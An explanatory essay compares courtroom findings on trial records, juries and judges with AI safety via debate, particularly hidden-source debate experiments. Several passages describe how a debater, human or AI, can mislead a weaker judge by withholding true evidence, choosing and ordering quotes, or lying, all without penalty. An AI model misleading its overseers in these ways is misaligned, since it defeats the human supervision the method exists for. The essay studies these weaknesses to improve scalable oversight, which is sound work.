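# Closed trial records and hidden or open-ended evidence: which courtroom findings apply to judging AI debates

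## What does the judge see in a trial, and what in an AI debate?

In AI debate, two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do or is less capable. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a training method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The judge decides which side gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that, over many debates, the systems learn that honesty wins.

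Like an AI debate, a trial has two advocates who want to win and a decision-maker who didn't witness the events in dispute. Courts have had a few centuries to learn what goes wrong in this arrangement, so what people have learned about trials could be useful for debates. But those findings may not all carry over, because they describe people who decided under particular conditions, including what they could see.

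### A civil case, from complaint to verdict

*Federal Courts and What They Do*, a Federal Judicial Center pamphlet for visitors to American courthouses, gives the example of a lumberyard that promises to sell wood to a construction company at an agreed price and fails to deliver. The company has to buy its wood elsewhere, and sues. Suppose also that the lumberyard claims the company cancelled the order, and that an email in the lumberyard's files shows its manager knew this was false.

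The company files a complaint and the lumberyard answers it. The court now has each side's account but no evidence. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that in the next stage, discovery, the two sides must give each other information such as the identity of witnesses and copies of documents. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, while a court reporter takes down every word. None of this was standard before the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect in 1938. CALI's *Exercise Seven*, a teaching text on civil procedure, describes how good advocates used to hide their evidence from their opponents and surprise them with it at trial.

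Under Rule 26, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, the only witnesses and documents a party must disclose without being asked are those it may use to support its own side. The lumberyard will not be using that email, so it need not hand it over until the company asks. The company can ask for anything relevant to either side's case, as long as it is not privileged (a lawyer's confidential advice, for example) and the effort of producing it is proportionate to what is at stake. A party that withholds something as privileged must say so and describe the item well enough for the other side to contest the claim.

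Courts can penalize parties that break these disclosure rules. A lawyer or the party must sign each disclosure, certifying that it is complete and correct to the best of the signer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Under Rule 37, a party that fails to disclose a document generally can't use it at trial. This does little to deter a party from hiding a document that hurts its own case, so the court can also tell the jury about the failure. If a party disobeys an order to produce, the court can treat the disputed facts as established against it or enter judgment for the other side. If the lumberyard deliberately destroyed the email to keep it from the company, the judge may instruct the jury to presume that the email was unfavourable to the lumberyard.

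The court sees little during discovery. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, lawyers must keep depositions, document requests and initial disclosures out of the court's files until someone uses them in the proceeding or the court orders otherwise, according to the court's *Filing of Discovery Documents*. Even then, the court accepts only the excerpts that bear directly on the matter before it. Most files never reach a fact-finder (the judge or jury who decides what happened), because more than nine in ten civil cases end without a trial, by the Federal Judicial Center's undated count, mostly because the parties settle.

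If the case goes to trial, the material shrinks again. Each side lists the witnesses and exhibits it expects to offer, the other side objects to some of them, and the judge decides what is admissible, meaning what the fact-finder may hear. Suppose the company's foreman starts telling the jury what a neighbour said she saw at the lumberyard. The lumberyard's lawyer will object that this is hearsay, and if the judge agrees, the jury either never hears the rest or is told to disregard the testimony. Judge and lawyers often argue such points at the bench, out of the jury's earshot, so the judge in a jury trial knows about evidence that the jury does not. In a bench trial, where there is no jury, the same judge who excludes evidence must then decide the case without it.

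The record that remains consists of the testimony, documents and exhibits that the judge has admitted. A court reporter takes down the proceedings word for word, and a clerk keeps track of the exhibits. After the last witness, the lawyers make their closing arguments and the judge instructs the jury. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.10 What Is Not Evidence*, a model instruction for federal civil trials, jurors may consider only the testimony and exhibits received into evidence, not what the lawyers say. The Judicial Council of California's equivalent, *CACI No. 5002. Evidence* (2023), also rules out anything the jurors saw or heard while court was not in session. The jury then decides whether the company's version is more likely true than not, the civil standard of proof, and returns a verdict.

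So the jury sees the email only if the company asked for it, the lumberyard produced it, somebody on the company's side noticed what it meant and offered it, and the judge let it in. The fact-finder decides on the record rather than on all the evidence that exists. It has seen the whole record, and both sides had the chance to contest it, but the parties know a good deal more than the record contains.

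### The debate proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent maximises its own chance of winning. The method therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

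"AI Safety via Debate" first illustrates debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read. The debate follows a single branch, and if both players are strong, the judge can learn something about the whole tree from the fact that neither could find a better branch.

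Complexity theory can model the judge as H, any algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, time that stays manageable as questions get bigger) and outputs true or false. If H answers a question q alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If an adviser supplies a supporting argument x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true", which make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

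For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob again says which count is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, and can check without help whether that last number is prime.

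Many questions have no such last step, which matters a lot for the comparison with courts. A judge can't calculate what is in a document that only the debaters can read. Irving and colleagues discuss this case briefly. When a question comes with too much material for a person to take in (a ten-gigapixel image, the whole internet), they let the agents reveal small parts of it, on the condition that the revealed part cannot be a lie. Two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody shows the coin. In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the agents also revealed parts of the evidence. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a handful of pixels of a handwritten digit, and the two agents chose which ones.

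Theorists are still working on the rules of AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems. The previous protocol for that class had guarantees only on average.

### One hidden-source debate, turn by turn

Most of what follows about AI debate in practice concerns hidden-source debates, experiments in which the debaters can read the source (the text or other material that settles the question) but the judge cannot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran such debates with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters were also human, many of them from New York University's debate team, except in a smaller set of sessions where GPT-4 debated instead.

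The source is a science fiction story, on average about 27,700 characters long. The judge gets a hard comprehension question about it and two possible answers, one of them right, and first writes down a probability for each. Since the story is fiction and the judge hasn't read it, that first guess is almost always near fifty-fifty. The software randomly assigns one answer to each debater. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they take turns.

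Each turn can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quoted from the story. The software highlights these verified quotes (Michael and colleagues call them "certified") so that the judge knows they are verbatim. They are the only part of the transcript that the judge doesn't have to take on trust. A side panel lists them in the order they appear in the story. The judge can ask questions, demand that a debater address a point, and revise the probabilities, which the debaters can see.

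The judge also decides when to stop. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who is certain of the right answer scores 0. Moving from 80% to 90% on the right answer adds about 0.17, which justifies three more rounds but not four. Without the penalty, a patient judge could keep the debate going until the debaters had quoted the entire story, and the knowledge gap under study would disappear. The human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average. When the judge stops, the judge's last probabilities become the verdict, and everyone learns the right answer.

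To test whether the second debater adds anything, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison they call consultancy. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, with a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. The judge still sees both answers and can question the consultant for as long as the score makes it worthwhile. The consultant gets twice the space a debater gets, 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation, so that each round contains as much material as a round of debate. The design is deliberately harsh, since a real adviser would presumably be right more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, though, that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy.

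The other baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without a debater or consultant. This amounts to guessing when the source is hidden, but it is a strong baseline when the judge can see the material, because the judge might then do well alone.

### Which part of a debate corresponds to the record

In a hidden-source debate, the judge sees the whole record, which is the transcript, including its quotes. The hidden story corresponds to the files that the parties built up before trial, which jurors don't see either. In both settings, the person deciding works from a small selection that two interested parties made from a larger body of material.

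The debaters' own prose matches its courtroom counterpart, the lawyer's argument, less closely. Jurors must not treat a lawyer's argument as evidence, but a debate judge has good reason to give some weight to a claim if the opponent, who has read the same story, leaves it unanswered. Michael and colleagues found that their debaters quoted less per round than their consultants did, and suspect this is because a claim needs less proof when an informed opponent has not refuted it.

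Two larger differences remain. Most debates have no duty of disclosure and no sanctions. This is partly harmless, because discovery exists to get material from one party to the other, and two debaters who have the same story have nothing to hand over. A litigant doesn't have to show the jury evidence that hurts its own case either, but it must give that evidence to the opponent, who will show it. However, debaters certify nothing, and nobody can tell the judge that a debater held something back. The original proposal did punish lying, by making a debater caught lying lose automatically. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters make mistakes, though their judges tended to turn against an exposed liar anyway. Withholding, which means leaving out true evidence without saying anything false, does a debater no harm unless the opponent supplies what is missing.

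The second difference is that the right answer to a debate question is in a source the judge isn't allowed to read. Anyone else could read the story in an afternoon and would usually find the answer, because the experimenters chose their questions to make this possible. They hide the story from the judge to imitate a future in which AI systems know far more than their supervisors. In a lawsuit, the answer may not be in anybody's files. The lumberyard's manager may have misremembered the call, and the email may be wrong. Debates are therefore much easier to score than trials, since the experimenter can look up who was right and a court mostly can't. The debate judge is also missing something that would have settled the question, which may or may not be true of a juror.

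### "Closed" and "open"

People call a trial record closed and a debate about the web open, but a hidden-source debate could be called either. The terms "closed" and "open" conflate three separate questions: whether the judge can see the source, whether both debaters can see it, and whether it has a boundary.

| Setting | Can the judge or fact-finder see the source? | Can both sides see it? | Does it have a boundary? |
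|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Only the part that reaches the record | As far as discovery reaches; not privileged material | Yes, once the evidence closes |
| Hidden-source debate | No, only quotes from it | Yes | Yes |
| Debate with everything visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate over open-ended evidence | Piece by piece, never the whole | Not necessarily the same parts | No |

The third row makes sense if the judge is less able than the debaters. A novice at the board game Go can see every stone that two champions see and still have no idea who is winning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this kind of gap. Its judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but is a weaker model than the one that produced the answer. The hidden story instead creates an information asymmetry, a difference in what the participants can see. Experiments on the two kinds of gap may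 give different results.

The first column is also a matter of degree. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Parrish and others that used the same collection of stories but let the judge read the text for 90 seconds. In those experiments, the debates did not significantly improve accuracy.

The vacation debate already belongs in the last row. Information about passport waiting times comes from no agreed collection of documents, and either side may bring up a fact the other has never heard of. Michael and colleagues expect later debates to need more evidence of this kind, including links to web pages for open-ended questions and perhaps proposals for new experiments for unsettled scientific ones. A trial is somewhat similar while the lawyers are still looking for witnesses, but court procedure closes the evidence on a set date, which a debate that draws on the web lacks unless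 someone sets one.

### Earlier comparisons with litigation

Michael and colleagues discuss the courtroom comparison. Defenders of the adversarial system hold that zealous advocates bring out the best evidence for each side. The critics they cite answer that the more skilful lawyer wins, that prosecutors have more money and better access to the crime scene than defendants, and that advocates ambush each other with secret evidence. These critics also say that trials are so costly that people bargain to avoid them, and that partisan handling distorts the facts. Many legal systems instead use a neutral magistrate, who runs the investigation and presents the evidence.

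They reply that several of these complaints don't apply to AI. The same model can argue both sides, which removes differences in skill and in access to information, and long debates are little burden when nobody has to sit in a courtroom. The neutral magistrate is not available, because that role would require an AI system that could be relied on to seek the truth, which is what the method is supposed to produce. They leave open whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth.

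This seems right, but it concerns only the gap between the advocates. Two copies of one model are well matched against each other, but both may be far ahead of the judge. Equal access also has to be arranged. Both copies have it when they are given the same story, but may not when each searches the web. Copies also presumably share more blind spots than opposing lawyers, who usually trained at different schools, so one copy is likely to miss the other's mistakes.

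AI debates could also borrow rules from evidence law. The law defines relevance broadly, so evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters even slightly more or less probable. Much of the rest of evidence law consists of exceptions, many of which exist because fact-finders are fallible. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, lets a court exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. To apply similar rules in debates, developers could train debaters not to make certain types of argument, or a mediator could remove such arguments before the judge reads them.

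The obvious objection is that legal rules serve other purposes besides finding the truth. Lawmakers may also have been wrong about which evidence misleads people. The Federal Judicial Center gives examples of rules that serve the truth and rules that serve other purposes. Courts exclude forced confessions and most hearsay because such evidence is unreliable. They also exclude evidence that a shop put up a "slippery when wet" sign after a customer fell, which may well be informative, because they want to encourage shops to put up signs. Attorney–client privilege similarly protects a relationship, even though it can make the truth harder to find. A designer of debates would therefore have to consider the purpose of each rule separately, and a rule against forced confessions has no very clear counterpart in an argument about a short story.

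Even the rules that do aim at truth need somebody to apply them. In a jury trial, the judge can read a disputed document, decide that it would mislead the jury, and exclude it. Nobody has this role in the hidden-source debates of Michael and colleagues. Their software can confirm that a quote is in the story but doesn't check whether it is misleading, and the debate judge hasn't read the surrounding pages.

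## What do we know about judges and juries who decide on the same record?

The judge in a jury trial hears the same witnesses as the jurors. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, of the University of Chicago, asked judges how they would have decided such trials alone. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) compares the judges' answers with the juries' verdicts. In many later studies of legal decisions, researchers similarly compare the decisions of several people who had the same material, or material that differed in one respect.

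The judges and jurors all have the same important information, unless the researcher arranged otherwise. Each finding below depends on this in some way.

### How often judges and juries agree

Kalven and Zeisel collected reports on 3,576 criminal trials from 555 judges. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated part of the study with data on felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. In the 2005 study, judges gave their own verdicts while the jury was deliberating. The table covers 318 of those trials. In both columns, a hung jury (one that can't reach a verdict) counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

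| | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| **Total agreement** | **78%** | **75%** |

The two totals are statistically indistinguishable, although the trials were nearly fifty years apart and juries had become much more representative of the population in the meantime. Agreement between judge and jury varied by location, from 64% of trials in Washington and 66% in the Bronx to 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, because lawyers choose which cases to plea bargain partly by what they expect from local juries, so the four courts may have tried quite different kinds of case.

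When judge and jury disagree, the jury usually acquits and the judge would have convicted. Kalven and Zeisel thought juries needed more proof than judges did to convict, and the newer data support this. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges to rate the evidence from 1 (weakest for the prosecution) to 7 (strongest). At a rating of 4, judges would have convicted in 65% of cases, while juries convicted in about half. At 5, judges would have convicted in over 90% and juries convicted in nearly 80%.

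Confusion seems to explain much less of the disagreement. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the cases the judge considered simple and 81% of those of medium complexity. They agreed in only 7 of the 13 most complex cases, but that is too few cases to establish much, so the finding covers ordinary criminal evidence and not very difficult evidence.

In both studies the judge's verdict was hypothetical, which is a weakness. A judge who wrote "guilty" on a questionnaire might have hesitated more if the verdict could have sent someone to prison.

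The comparison makes sense only because judge and jury watched the same trial. If they had heard different witnesses, that alone might explain a disagreement. The judge did sometimes know facts the jury didn't, which Kalven and Zeisel listed as a minor cause of disagreement.

### Strong evidence and jurors' traits

On the whole, researchers have found that a juror's background matters less than the evidence. Lawyers put a lot of effort into choosing jurors, which suggests that they expect background to matter.

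It is hard to test whether the strength of the evidence predicts the jury's verdict, because someone has to rate that strength. In the study by Eisenberg and colleagues, jurors filled in their forms after the verdict, and a juror who has just voted to convict will presumably call the evidence strong. The judge's rating is a better measure because the judge gave it before knowing what the jury would do. Juries convicted in 98 of the 113 cases where the judge rated the evidence strong, 91 of the 149 where the judge rated it medium, and 12 of the 26 where the judge rated it weak. The judge's rating therefore predicts the jury's verdict fairly well, although juries still convicted in nearly half of the few cases that judges thought weak.

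Eisenberg and colleagues used regressions to compare how the strength of the evidence and the make-up of the jury were associated with verdicts. Juries convicted more often when the evidence was stronger in every model that included evidence strength, whether the judge or the jurors rated it. The make-up of the jury had much less consistent effects. Juries that acquitted when the judge would have convicted were on average 37% African American, against 20% to 23% in the other groups of cases, but the regressions did not show that juries with more African American members were more likely to acquit. In two of the eight models, such juries were significantly more likely to convict. Juries with more men convicted somewhat more often, though not reliably.

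These regressions describe whole juries, so they can't rule out that race or sex affects the votes of individual jurors before the group settles on a verdict.

Myers, in *Rule Departures and Making Law*, reached a similar conclusion from a sample of felony jury trials. Verdicts followed the evidence of guilt and the defendant's credibility as a witness. Juries departed from the legal rules only to a limited extent, for reasons that included the defendant's choice of victim and the seriousness of the charge. Dennis Devine and colleagues reviewed several decades of jury research and also found that the strength of the evidence had a large effect, while the demographic traits of individual jurors had a small one. Jurors' attitudes and pretrial publicity also had some effect.

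The evidence has less influence on the verdict when it is evenly balanced. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) cites figures from work by Gastwirth and Sinclair on a subset of Kalven and Zeisel's cases. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases that the judge called clear (91%), but in only 307 of the 516 that the judge called close (about 60%). Kalven and Zeisel's explanation was that close evidence "liberates" jurors to act on values that the law doesn't recognise. Random mistakes would also produce more disagreement in close cases, but presumably in both directions. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes the disagreements as overwhelmingly towards leniency. However, a jury that demands more proof than the judge would show the same pattern.

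This finding requires that whoever rates the evidence has seen what the jury saw. Even then, the ratings are rough. When Spencer sorted them into weak, medium and strong, the judge and jury agreed on the category in only 56% of cases. The judge of a hidden-source debate can rate only the evidence that the debaters chose to quote.

### The same hundred sentences in a different order

Each witness usually tells a jury only part of what happened. A police officer describes the arrest, a pathologist describes the wound, and a neighbour describes an argument from the week before. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that jurors build these parts into a story, in which people have goals and one event causes another. Jurors fill the gaps from their general knowledge of how such events usually go, then choose whichever of the verdicts the judge has described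 best fits the story. On this view, called the story model, jurors base their decision on their own summary of the evidence rather than on the evidence itself.

Pennington and Hastie found in interviews that jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories. In a memory test, people were also more likely to "recognise" a sentence as part of the evidence if it belonged to the story behind their own verdict, even if they had never heard it. But both results could also have occurred if people chose a verdict first and made up the story afterwards. To test whether the story affects the verdict, Pennington and Hastie needed to make one story easier to build without changing the evidence.

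The experiment used a recorded summary of a real murder trial in which the defendant claimed self-defence. As mock jurors, 130 students listened to 100 sentences, 50 for each side, with the prosecution always first. Each side's sentences were in either story order, which follows the events as they happened, or witness order, which follows the testimony at the original trial. The percentages of students who chose "guilty" were as follows.

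| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Each side did better when its own evidence was in story order. The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order than when only the defense's was. The students also rated evidence in story order as stronger, and their rating of one side's evidence depended partly on how the other side's was arranged.

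An opening statement can have a similar effect. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that previewed the prosecution's story, and 40% convicted after one that previewed the defence's story. Hastie also claims that a weak defence story is worse than none, but the evidence is thin. Conviction rates were 48% to 54% with a weak story and 42% to 45% without one, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The results do suggest that a weak story doesn't help much.

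Order matters in other ways too, and researchers disagree about how. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, held that evidence heard late in a trial has more influence. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982; not the Pennington of the story experiments) argued that earlier studies had not imitated courtroom procedure closely enough. In an experiment that kept the structure of a criminal trial, mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first. It is safest to conclude only that the order of evidence can change verdicts, without assuming that one position is always best.

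Pennington and Hastie could attribute the 47 points to arrangement because every student heard the same 100 sentences. Debaters with a hidden source choose both what to quote and when, so a judge who finds one side's account more coherent may be responding to either choice. The side panel in Michael and colleagues' debates, which listed quotes in their original order, may have reduced the advantage of good arrangement, but it did not show sentences that neither debater quoted.

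### Expectations formed before the evidence

A fact-finder may also start with an idea of how cases like this one usually turn out. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a person who investigates a dispute alone tends to settle early on a familiar explanation and then pay less attention to whatever doesn't fit. With an advocate on each side, the fact-finder has a reason to keep considering both explanations longer.

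Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether the way a case is presented changes how much prior expectations influence the verdict in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). Some participants first read about earlier cases that led them to expect a particular outcome. Everyone then heard the facts of a new case about a fight, either from one person or from two opposing advocates who each presented the facts on their own side. The expectation had less influence on the verdict when two advocates presented the case.

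This is probably the courtroom finding that sounds most like an argument for AI debate, because comparing one presenter with two resembles comparing consultancy with debate. But the single presenter in the 1972 experiment gave the facts on both sides, while a consultant argues for one answer and can leave out whatever favours the other. The experiment therefore shows that two advocates have an advantage over a neutral presenter, who is harder to outperform than a consultant.

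The participants also received the same facts under both procedures. Nobody had to look for evidence or was able to hide it, so the experiment isolates the effect of presentation. It is also unclear how much of this benefit a hidden-source debate could offer, because a judge who begins near fifty-fifty has little expectation to correct. The finding may be more relevant when a judge has strong opinions about the question, as might happen in medicine or economics.

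### Evidence that the judge should ignore

Fact-finders sometimes learn about evidence that the law forbids them to use, most obviously in bench trials, and must then try to disregard it.

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave real judges short written cases. Some judges received a version that included inadmissible information, and others received the same case without it. If judges could disregard such information completely, the two groups should on average have decided alike.

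In several of the cases, judges were influenced by information they were supposed to ignore, including a settlement demand, a conversation protected by attorney–client privilege, a plaintiff's criminal record and an alleged rape victim's sexual history. The information affected even some judges who had themselves ruled it inadmissible. But judges did ignore a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had had good enough grounds to search.

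It's not clear why judges succeeded in those two cases. It may be because criminal procedure gives them a definite rule and a lot of practice with it, whereas a settlement demand looks like a good indication of what a claim is worth. If so, an instruction to disregard something may not work equally well for every kind of evidence.

The two groups in this experiment saw files that differed only in the item under study, so Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski could measure its effect. They also knew that the judges should have ignored that item. Researchers can test whether a fact-finder has used forbidden material only if someone has first defined what is forbidden, and in a trial the rules of admissibility define it.

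### Identical files for real judges

Most mock jurors in these experiments were students or members of the public. Judges might be less easily swayed because they have legal training and much more practice. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe a small pilot in which four trial judges decided two of the cases that the mock jurors had heard. Like the jurors, the judges made stories out of the evidence, but they knew from the start what the law required for each verdict and looked for evidence on those points. They also paid more attention to the credibility of witnesses, and often reached a verdict by comparing the case with one they had decided before. This description is plausible, but four judges are too few to establish much.

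Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran a more realistic test in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal, with briefs and other legal documents, as in a real appeal. They randomly varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was a sympathetic person, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect and the defendant's character had a large one, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

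With only 32 judges, the earlier study could easily have missed an effect of precedent. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues therefore ran a larger version, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), with 299 judges from seven countries. They again barely detected any effect of precedent, and estimated it to be smaller than the effects of irrelevant features such as the defendant's character.

The written reasons also matter for AI debate, because designers may want to use a judge's explanation to check the verdict. These judges gave reasons that looked legally respectable but left out something that had influenced the result. No one could have detected the omission from a single judgment, and Spamann and Klöhn found it only by giving other judges the same file with a different defendant.

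*Inside the Bankruptcy Judge's Mind* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2006) reports similar tests of federal bankruptcy judges, who are specialists. The judges were susceptible to anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, and to how a choice was worded. A debtor's race or apology had little effect on them. The paper does not conclude that specialists decide better or worse than generalists, partly because the two groups had not faced the same problems. A proper comparison would give both groups the same file, preferably one whose right answer is known. Without that, it's hard to say whether experience as a specialist improves a judge's decisions or mainly makes the judge faster and more confident.

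### Agreement is not accuracy

A judge and jury can agree on a wrong verdict, for example when both believe a witness who lies convincingly, so 78% agreement doesn't mean that 78% of verdicts were right. Chance alone would also produce much of that agreement. In Kalven and Zeisel's cases, judges would have convicted about 84% of the time and juries did so about 68% of the time. Random verdicts at those rates would agree in 62% of cases, and the chance figure for the newer data is the same. Spencer leaves out hung juries, which raises the actual agreement rates to 80% in Kalven and Zeisel's data and 77% in the newer data.

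"Accurate" can also mean two things. On what Spencer calls the procedural view, a verdict is correct if it applies the law properly to the proof offered, so a jury should acquit a guilty person when the proof is too weak. On the omniscient view, a verdict is correct if an impartial observer with complete and true information would reach it.

Researchers can still learn about accuracy from disagreement, because when the judge and jury split between "guilty" and "not guilty", exactly one of them is wrong. They disagreed in about 23% of the newer cases, so their two error rates must average at least 11.5%. The average could be much higher, because this figure leaves out every case in which both were wrong.

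To estimate those cases, Spencer starts with two simplifying assumptions: judge and jury are equally accurate, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If each is right with probability p, both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate a is the sum of the two:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

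which gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1)).

For the newer data, a is 0.769, so p is about 0.87. For Kalven and Zeisel's data, a is 0.798, so p is about 0.89. The equation also has a second solution, in which judge and jury are right only 13% of the time and agree because they are usually wrong together. Agreement rates alone can't rule this out. Spencer takes the higher solution, which implies that about one jury verdict in eight or nine is wrong.

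Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and Spencer argues that the estimate is therefore probably too high. Judges know more law than jurors and may have seen more evidence. If they are right 10 percentage points more often than juries, the estimate of jury accuracy in the newer data falls from 87% to 82%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since the same witness can mislead both judge and jury. If this makes them agree 6.5 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, that alone lowers the estimate to 82%. If juries were instead right 10 points more often than judges, the estimate would rise to 92%.

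When a judge and jury decide on the same record, their disagreements are easy to interpret. But the record also gives both the same gaps and the same false testimony, and the mistakes that result look like agreement in the research.

Spencer also tried to separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, using a statistical model that draws on the ratings of the evidence and treats the true verdict as an unobserved variable. One version estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty, and that about one in ten convicted defendants was not guilty. These estimates are much less reliable than the first one. The model assumes that the judge's and jury's verdicts are unrelated once the truth and both ratings of the evidence are known. Spencer admits that this is an oversimplification, because strong but misleading evidence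 can fool both. The sample was also small, and the four courts do not represent the country.

*Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) applies the theory of standardised tests to 1,318 adults eligible for jury service, who decided five short invented cases. Its statistical model infers the correct verdicts from the pattern of their answers, much as one could reconstruct an exam's answer key from the students' papers. The inferred verdicts consistently matched those that followed from the judge's instructions. This is accuracy only in the procedural sense, because there was no real crime behind the cases.

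Order experiments also reveal errors even when nobody knows the right verdict. In the story-order experiment, 78% of one group of students and 31% of another chose "guilty" on the same evidence. If the right verdict was guilty, 69% of the second group were wrong, and if it was not guilty, 78% of the first group were.

Most debate experiments don't need any of this, because they have an answer key. A debate judge's accuracy isn't directly comparable to Spencer's 87%, because the two have different baselines. In the version of Spencer's model described above, about 72% of the defendants were guilty, so a jury that convicted everybody would have been right 72% of the time. A debate judge who always picks the first of two randomly ordered answers is right half the time.

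## How complete is the record on which a court decides?

Once the evidence closes, neither side can add to the record, but much may still be missing from it. Kaplan explains in *Evidence* that in the Anglo-American system, each party is responsible for finding and presenting the evidence for its own version of the facts. If neither party finds a piece of evidence, or neither wants to present it, the fact-finder decides without it.

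### How evidence goes missing

The lumberyard manager's email might not reach the jury even if nobody hid it. It might be privileged or inadmissible, or the company might not ask for it or might not understand it. The lumberyard might also search its files honestly and miss the email because the manager wrote "the Tuesday job" instead of the customer's name.

*What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know* (Gross, 2017) describes two Detroit cases in which the missing evidence would have helped the defence. In one, Edward Carter spent 35 years in prison for a rape in 1974, although he had been in custody for theft when it happened. He told his lawyer this, but she did nothing to prove it and never found out that his blood type didn't match the rapist's.

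Rayshard Futrell received a life sentence for a murder in 2009. The police had a shop's surveillance video that showed him near the scene in clothes unmistakably different from the killer's. Nobody presented the video at the trial, and it is unclear whether his trial lawyer received it.

It is hard to measure how often a court's record is incomplete, because someone has to know what is missing. One solution is for researchers to supply all the evidence themselves.

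### Law students who had to pay for facts

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested a standard defence of the adversary system, that partisan lawyers investigate harder and so bring out more of the relevant facts.

In one experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in an invented criminal case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, met in a tavern after gambling heavily together. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The question was whether the stabbing was justified self-defence. The students had five chances to buy further facts from the experimenter with points they wanted to keep. Each new fact took more points than the last, much as a real investigation gets more expensive once a lawyer has found the obvious things.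 The students then chose which facts to send to the decision-maker.

Half the students were partisans, who had to advance one party's interests and expected their pay to depend partly on the verdict. The other half were neutral investigators, who had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay didn't depend on the result. The experimenters also told each student whether the opposing attorney was partisan or neutral, and controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side. For two neutral students, "side" means one of the two parties. The table gives the average number of facts each student bought.

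| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Partisan facing a partisan | Neutral facing a neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the facts were going against their own side. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral students stopped once they felt sure what had happened, while partisans stopped once they had enough to win. A partisan with a good case reaches that point early.

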